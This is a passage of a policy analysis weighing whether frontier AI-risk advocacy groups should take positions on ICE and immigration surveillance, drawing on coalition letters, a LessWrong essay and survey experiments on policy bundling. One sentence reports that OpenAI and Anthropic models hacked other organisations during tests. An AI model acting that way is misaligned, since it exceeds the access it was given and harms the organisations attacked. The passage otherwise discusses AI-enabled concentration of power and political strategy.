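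A separate conservative organisation can still attract suspicion. Humans First, which campaigns for an "America First AI policy", has a Tea Party veteran as its chair and a 2016 Trump surrogate as its spokesman. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets had disowned the group and that critics had accused it of being a left-aligned front, pointing to liberals with anti-Trump signs at its protests against data centres. A source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

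Bannon is harder to dismiss as a front for the left. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the president to have powerful models tested and approved, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump backed out of signing an order on AI that week, then signed one in early June that set up voluntary reviews. It is unclear whether the letter influenced him, but the signatories could make their request without being asked for their views on ICE.

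Congressional staff may not study the differences closely. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress (2013)* proposes that they save effort by judging whether a coalition is credible instead of working through its claims. If so, an office would look at who runs and funds the two groups before reading what either had written about ICE. Hawley's letter on anti-ICE protests was mostly about donors. Carson has roles at both ARI and Public First, which shows how few people lead this field.

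The second group would therefore need its own donors, board and lobbyists, and ideally a record of disagreeing with the first in public. Leicht argues that real disagreement looks less like an influence campaign. If the two groups privately agreed to divide the work and the agreement leaked, the second would probably lose more Republican trust than it would have by criticising ICE.

Separation could also work too well, because if Republicans don't blame the second group for what the first said, progressives may not credit it either. Suppose both groups back the same bill, and the statement on ICE earns the bill half the credit and half the blame it would get if everyone treated the groups as one. At the illustrative model's original figures, the bill has 0.975 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.89, of its baseline chance, slightly worse than the 0.90 for silence. If progressives still give half the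 credit but Republicans assign only a quarter of the blame, the result is 0.975 × 0.975 × 0.98, or about 0.93. Dividing the work helps only if progressives are readier to give credit than Republicans are to assign blame.

### What progressive partners asked for

There is no public record of a civil rights or immigrant-rights group leaving the coalition, complaining or setting conditions because a frontier-risk group had not spoken about ICE, but such complaints could easily have stayed private. Judging by their names, none of the 47 organisations that wrote to Trahan works mainly on immigrants' rights, so the groups most likely to object may never have been in the coalition.

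But organisations that oppose ICE kept working with frontier-risk groups after the Minneapolis shootings. Indivisible chapters in Washington State, for example, signed the January letter calling for ICE's funding to be blocked, and chapters in Massachusetts joined ARI's petition four months later. The May letter to Trahan criticised Trump allies at Palantir for funding the industry's super PAC but did not mention the company's work for ICE, which would have been easy to add. ARI's partners may not have seen ARI as silent on ICE, however, since Carson's super PAC network had run an ad condemning ICE raids.

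On the available evidence, progressive allies punish a deal on state laws far more readily than silence about immigration. Trahan had been a trusted ally, but within a month of the news that she was negotiating over preemption, she faced a coalition letter, a hostile poll and attack ads. A frontier-risk group that endorsed her draft would probably have lost some of its progressive allies.

Progressive legislators have also supported AI safety measures without raising ICE. On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Greg Casar of Texas chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and the 19 signatories include Rashida Tlaib, who has called for ICE's abolition. The signatories cited the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had hacked other organisations during tests, and warned of a "much larger catastrophe".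 They also wrote about job losses, but not about immigration. Bernie Sanders has likewise called for a pause on advanced AI without asking safety groups to take a position on ICE.

This happened while Democrats were in the minority and had few hearings to withhold. Their new committee chairs could be more demanding. If they aren't, the illustrative model's 10% reduction in a bill's chance of a floor vote due to silence is much too high. With a 2% reduction, silence would leave the bill at 0.98 of its baseline chance. A general position on surveillance lowered the chance of a signature or override by 3% in the model, so it would have to raise the chance of a floor vote about 1% above the baseline to match silence.

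Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus, may offer a way to do that. Axios reported in August that he was looking for libertarian Republicans to help him close the loopholes that let brokers collect and sell Americans' data. A frontier-risk group that joined him would be doing him a favour on an issue he chose, without having to mention ICE.

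## Whether AI safety advocates should stay out of immigration disputes

Helping Casar with data brokers would take a frontier-risk group slightly outside its field, and some AI safety advocates think it shouldn't do even that. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the fullest case for staying out and lists immigration among the subjects to avoid.

### The asteroid and the zoning tweets

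The essay opens with a thought experiment about an asteroid that is as likely as not to strike Earth in 2035. The astronomer who found it warns Congress and sets up an institute to deflect it, but she keeps tweeting about zoning reform between appearances. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how serious the threat is if she has attention to spare, and they will start to treat it as one more political cause.

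The author thinks advocates should engage in some politics, since they are asking governments to regulate computing power, control exports and sign treaties. The author calls these subjects "load-bearing" because the mission depends on them, and calls everything else "hobby politics", including opinions on the Middle East, immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco. An advocate who comments on those other subjects reduces the whole movement's credibility with people who don't already agree.

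One commenter applied the asteroid argument to Richard Stallman, a free software campaigner who posts about climate change almost every day but also about many other topics. The commenter had never doubted that Stallman took climate change seriously. The author replied that every unrelated opinion still pushes away some people who would otherwise listen. This claim is weaker than the one about the astronomer and easier to believe, because people may well accept that an advocate is sincere about AI and still dislike the advocate's other views.

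The essay argues that AI safety advocates need to stay out of other political disputes even though hardly anyone wants humanity to die, because climate campaigners had an equally universal message, about protecting the planet for the next generation, and their cause still became partisan. It gives three reasons why this happened. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades and billions of dollars making the issue look left-wing. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international coordination, resembled what the left already wanted. And activists took positions on so many other causes that persuadable Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

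Only the last of these reasons is about second causes. The other two would have hurt the climate movement even if it had stuck to climate, and they also apply to AI, because the industry funds Leading the Future and a testing requirement is a regulation. The author doesn't estimate how much each reason contributed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much silence on other subjects would have helped. Another commenter thought the account was too simple, noting that prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split roughly in half on climate action.

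The author concludes, more modestly than the essay's title suggests, that bipartisan support is unstable, that opponents will try to destroy it, and that advocates shouldn't give them material for attacks. (The ads that tied Alex Bores to ICE suggest that opponents can also create their own.) The author proposes three rules: safety organisations should take no positions on anything except AI risk; the more public a person's role, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves; and the movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

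### Where ICE surveillance fits

How many people the government should deport is clearly hobby politics in the author's sense. ELITE, the application that shows ICE officers a map of potential targets, is harder to classify because it is both an immigration enforcement tool and a case of a government using software to decide whom to look for. The essay mentions immigration only in a list and doesn't discuss surveillance.

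If a group's only aim is to pass a bill on testing frontier models, a statement on ICE is outside its mission, because the bill would work equally well whatever ICE did with Medicaid addresses. But the author describes the movement's aims more broadly, as making sure that humanity doesn't die and isn't "fully disempowered". A government that can cheaply watch everyone could be one route to disempowerment, so for a group that takes this seriously, limits on surveillance are part of the mission.

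They don't all serve it equally well, though. A law against buying location data without a warrant would restrain every agency, under this president and the next. Cancelling one Palantir contract would restrain one agency until it found another supplier, and defunding ICE would mostly change immigration policy. So the issues that a frontier-risk group can most easily call essential are roughly those that a general position on surveillance would cover.

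The "kill switch" bill, which would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency shutdown power, is an exception. A group deciding whether to endorse it has to judge whether the department would use that power responsibly, and ICE's handling of the Medicaid files is relevant evidence. An honest assessment might have to name ICE for reasons unrelated to immigration. The author's rule against opinions on other subjects doesn't apply here, because the group would be giving an opinion on an AI bill.

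### The argument from concentrated power

A commenter on the essay thinks AI will kill everyone, most likely by first creating an extreme imbalance of power between people, such as a dictatorship, which turns into something worse. The commenter believes much of the AI safety movement is making this more likely, because some researchers are developing ways to align AI with the few people who control it, and some advocates propose laws and treaties that would restrict AI to those few. The commenter wants the movement to be much warier of power and therefore shift towards the left.

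If this is right, state surveillance is central to the problem. A would-be dictator has to find opponents, which used to take many informers, clerks and police officers, some of whom might refuse. With software that combines government records and ranks people's likely addresses, the state needs fewer people to cooperate. ICE's current tools are modest by the standards of frontier AI, but the agency already has the pooled data, and better models would make that data more useful.

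Whether someone should accept the argument depends largely on how they expect a catastrophe to happen. Limits on ICE do little for a person who mainly fears that a model will escape its developer's control. They do more for someone who fears that a small group will use obedient models to seize power, and who should also worry about which officials a frontier-risk bill puts in charge.

The argument is also hard to limit. Power depends on courts, elections, the press and campaign money, so a group that opposed every concentration of power would soon take positions on all of them. It could instead address only cases where AI adds to what a government can do. Those would include ELITE and the AI agents that help contractors trace people, but not the number of deportations, and probably not the tax-data agreement, under which one agency looks up addresses for another.

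Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents a related argument from Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First. McCoy thinks protests will grow around surveillance, jobs, children and data centres, and calls these "symptoms" of unaccountable investors and executives trying to concentrate power in their companies. This overlaps only partly with the case for speaking about ICE, because McCoy's main target is corporate power and ICE is part of the state, though a company such as Palantir connects the two.

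Leicht told Transformer he feared that a popular movement would try to address everyone's concerns and end up dropping existential risk. The article argues in response that existential risk already came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so it may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. But the article also cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE did. If that poll is right, a group that wants to mobilise angry voters can do so on AI alone and has little need to draw on anger at ICE.

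### Whether avoiding the left has cost the movement allies

Another critic of the essay complains that safety-minded people have been "allergic to the left". Many of them joined frontier AI companies to work on alignment, and the critic calls them "enablers" because the companies ended up racing one another and working with the US government. The critic argues that if they had belonged to the left, they would have distrusted the profit motive and opposed the companies from outside.

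The author replied that most employees of AI companies are apolitical people who like interesting technical work. The author also thinks the left is a poor partner for a movement that expects AI to transform the world, because much of the left regards AI as a scam. The critic answered that the left is broad enough to include people who fear extinction, and the author agreed that Bernie Sanders is a prominent example.

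Sanders's contact with AI safety advocates is also a reason to doubt that their silence about ICE has driven the left away. Transformer reports that in February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone, at their research institute's offices in Berkeley. Some people on the left are hostile, however. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", referring to effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that helped fund early AI safety research. This hostility seems to have more to do with the movement's money and closeness to the industry than with its silence on immigration, so a statement on ICE would probably not end it.

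The author answers the critic mainly by arguing that the movement needs Republicans. Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028 whatever happened in the midterms, they might win again, and their support would matter a great deal even if they lost. The author names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who take the dangers seriously.

The midterms have made the argument for staying out less urgent without refuting it. With 56 senators, Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 needed for cloture, and a bill will also need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. The argument is weaker where it assumes that speaking about other subjects brings "no real benefit" to the main cause. Democrats will chair the committees from January, so goodwill on the left may help, though the argument includes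 no estimate of how much.

### The risk of looking opportunistic

How officials interpret a group's motives may matter as much as what the group says. In May 2025, Leicht warned in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that many AI policy organisations were rewriting their proposals to suit Trump. Groups that had spent years calling for regulation in the language of the left were now promising to "beat China". He thought Republican staff would see through this. The administration might previously have regarded such a group as a fairly neutral expert, but would now see it as a political actor that had tried to manipulate it.

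Leicht argued that a group can convince Republicans of its loyalty only by making commitments that lose it support elsewhere. He thought the most likely outcome was that a group would fail to influence Republicans but look right-wing enough for Democrats to reject it. He saw real advantages in a reputation for independent expertise, which would also last through a change of power.

Leicht was writing about groups that courted the right, but since the midterms the temptation has been to court the left. A group that said nothing about ICE in 2025 and 2026 might start objecting in January 2027, just as Democrats take over the committees. Republicans could then reasonably conclude that it had been hiding its views, and progressives might give it little credit for speaking once it was safe. Leicht also thought that just after a party takes power is about the worst time to seek its favour, because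 so many other organisations are doing the same.

An AI safety group could more easily justify speaking about immigration surveillance if it had already published work on government surveillance, or if it were responding to something within its expertise, such as a court filing about an AI tool. Silence can also look opportunistic, particularly if a leaked email shows that a group shares its progressive allies' objections to ICE but keeps quiet to please Republican offices. A public rule about which subjects the group covers, adopted before any particular controversy, would protect it better than deciding privately whether to speak.

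### What happens when researchers add a second issue

The essay's author assumes taking up a second cause drives supporters away, while critics on the left assume it attracts them. Experiments on other subjects offer some support for each view.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested the strategy behind the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan to tackle climate change and inequality together. They ran two conjoint experiments in which a representative sample of 2,476 Americans judged packages drawn from 40 climate, social and economic policies. Conjoint experiments vary the contents of each package at random, so researchers can work out how much each policy raises or lowers support.

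Researchers quoted in Common Dreams (2020) report that adding economic items, such as a job guarantee and retraining for fossil fuel workers, raised support for a climate package by an average of 12 percentage points. Social items such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage raised it by 11 points. The economic items did not reduce Republican support, but government-run health insurance and free college did, even though they raised support overall.

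Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. In 2021 they divided 2,521 adults, half liberal and half conservative, into five groups. One group rated four climate policies on their own, and the others rated the same policies with an extra policy attached. Support ran from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

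| Policy added | Average change in support | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social justice, such as an equity commission | −0.05 | No gain | About −0.09 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Roads, bridges and rail | −0.01, not significant | No clear change | No clear change |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | About −0.12 | No gain |

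No addition raised support. The pause on regulations was meant to attract conservatives, but it only drove away liberals. A frontier-risk group that praised ICE to please Republicans could also lose liberals without winning over Republicans.

The two studies agree more than they seem to. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* reports a suggestion from Matthew Burgess, who worked on the later study, that "the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative". Adding economic policies is therefore safer than adding social ones. An audit of ELITE wouldn't give anyone a job or a cheaper home, so a position on ICE is probably one of the riskier, social additions.

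Both studies bundled policies together, whereas a frontier-risk group would keep ICE out of its bill and merely be known to hold a view on the agency. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024), a set of survey experiments with about 6,500 US adults, is a closer match. In the main experiment, people read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, and some also saw the same source take a side on abortion.

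When readers disagreed with the source about abortion, the argument for the trade agreement won 13 percentage points less support than it did alone. That left support about 11 points lower than among people who had read nothing. The argument against the agreement lost about 20 points of its effect. When readers agreed with the source about abortion, the arguments became no more persuasive.

Presenting the source as non-partisan did not remove the effect, so a group can't rely on calling itself non-partisan to avoid it. But the effect disappeared when the two opinions came from different sources, which favours Leicht's proposal for many separate organisations, as long as the audience can tell them apart. The effect also depends on the audience disagreeing with the source. Many Republicans already want warrants for searches of Americans' data, so a general position on surveillance should put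 off fewer of them than a stance on ICE would.

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) studied how a political statement affects an expert organisation's reputation. The scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. In the summer of 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

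The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in Nature by 0.85 standard deviations on whether it was well informed and by 0.63 on whether it was unbiased. The first drop was more than twice the existing gap between them and Biden supporters. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for Nature's, and the share was 14 points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of the candidates.

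Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists generally, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, which supports the essay's claim that one advocate's loss of credibility affects the others. But this loss was much smaller than the loss of trust in Nature, and Zhang cautions that it may not extend beyond famous journals. Trust in Nature fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who hadn't expected an endorsement as among those who were sure it had made one. A group with a reputation for neutrality might therefore lose more trust by criticising ICE than one that Republicans already place on the left.

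But Nature endorsed a candidate, which is a stronger step than criticising an agency. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. Zhang leaves open whether criticising the Trump administration without endorsing its opponent would have done the same damage, and a statement on ICE would be closer to that kind of criticism. People can also lose trust in an organisation without changing their minds about the problem it describes. The endorsement didn't significantly change Trump supporters' belief in human-caused climate change, even after they read a statement on the subject attributed to Nature.

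Expert neutrality seems to have some value of its own. The 2025 paper *Endorsements vs. information* reports that when Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, endorsed the COVID-19 vaccine in October 2020, the share of people who intended to get it rose by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement lowered it by 9 points and divided people by party.

None of these experiments tested a message about AI or a statement on ICE. Immigration enforcement may provoke weaker reactions than abortion, or stronger ones in a year when federal agents have killed citizens.

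### From voters to legislators

These studies measured members of the public, who had to read what the researchers gave them. Few voters will see a nonprofit's statement on ICE, but a Republican aide who works with the group might, especially if a rival lobbyist sends it over. The aide will also know things that survey participants don't, such as whether the group's technical advice has been reliable and what its other allies can offer.

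Legislators often accept policy combinations that voters dislike. Marshall and colleagues point out that legislators bundle policies to win particular votes, as when Democrats added help for oil and gas producers to their 2022 climate law to get Senator Joe Manchin's support. A Republican who wants an AI bill for other reasons can similarly overlook a supporter's views on ICE. But Marshall and colleagues also cite research showing that legislators reject compromises when they fear punishment from primary voters. An association that becomes public could therefore hurt a group more than one known only to staff.

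The Green New Deal also shows that a party's legislators may not support a policy that its voters like. Mother Jones' *The Green New Deal Is Really Popular* described early polling that found wide support, even among Republicans, with a warning that this support could erode if the debate became more partisan. Mulholland's later *The Green New Deal is Incredibly Popular*, written for the progressive pollster Data for Progress, reported that each Green New Deal bill the pollster tested had some support from Republican voters but none from Republicans in Congress. A frontier-risk group that makes a statement on ICE could likewise keep the sympathy of Republican voters but lose the support of Republican legislators.

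Representatives can also misjudge their voters. In *Voter Attitudes and Climate Policy*, a presentation to state legislators, Bergquist (2019) cited research showing that legislators underestimate public support for climate policy. If Republicans in Congress make the same error about AI, advocates might win more votes by showing them polls from their own districts than they would lose by speaking out about ICE.

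The finding that agreement adds nothing would matter most in the illustrative model, where an ICE-specific position raised the chance of a floor vote by 5%. If progressive allies instead respond the same way to speech and silence, that chance is 0.98 of its baseline in both cases. The bill's overall chance is then 0.98 of its baseline with silence, about 0.95 with a general surveillance position (0.98 × 0.97), and about 0.81 with an ICE-specific position (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.92). But the participants in Bonomi's experiments hadn't asked the source for its opinion on abortion. A progressive organisation that has asked a partner to speak about ICE may resent a refusal, and none of the experiments measured that.
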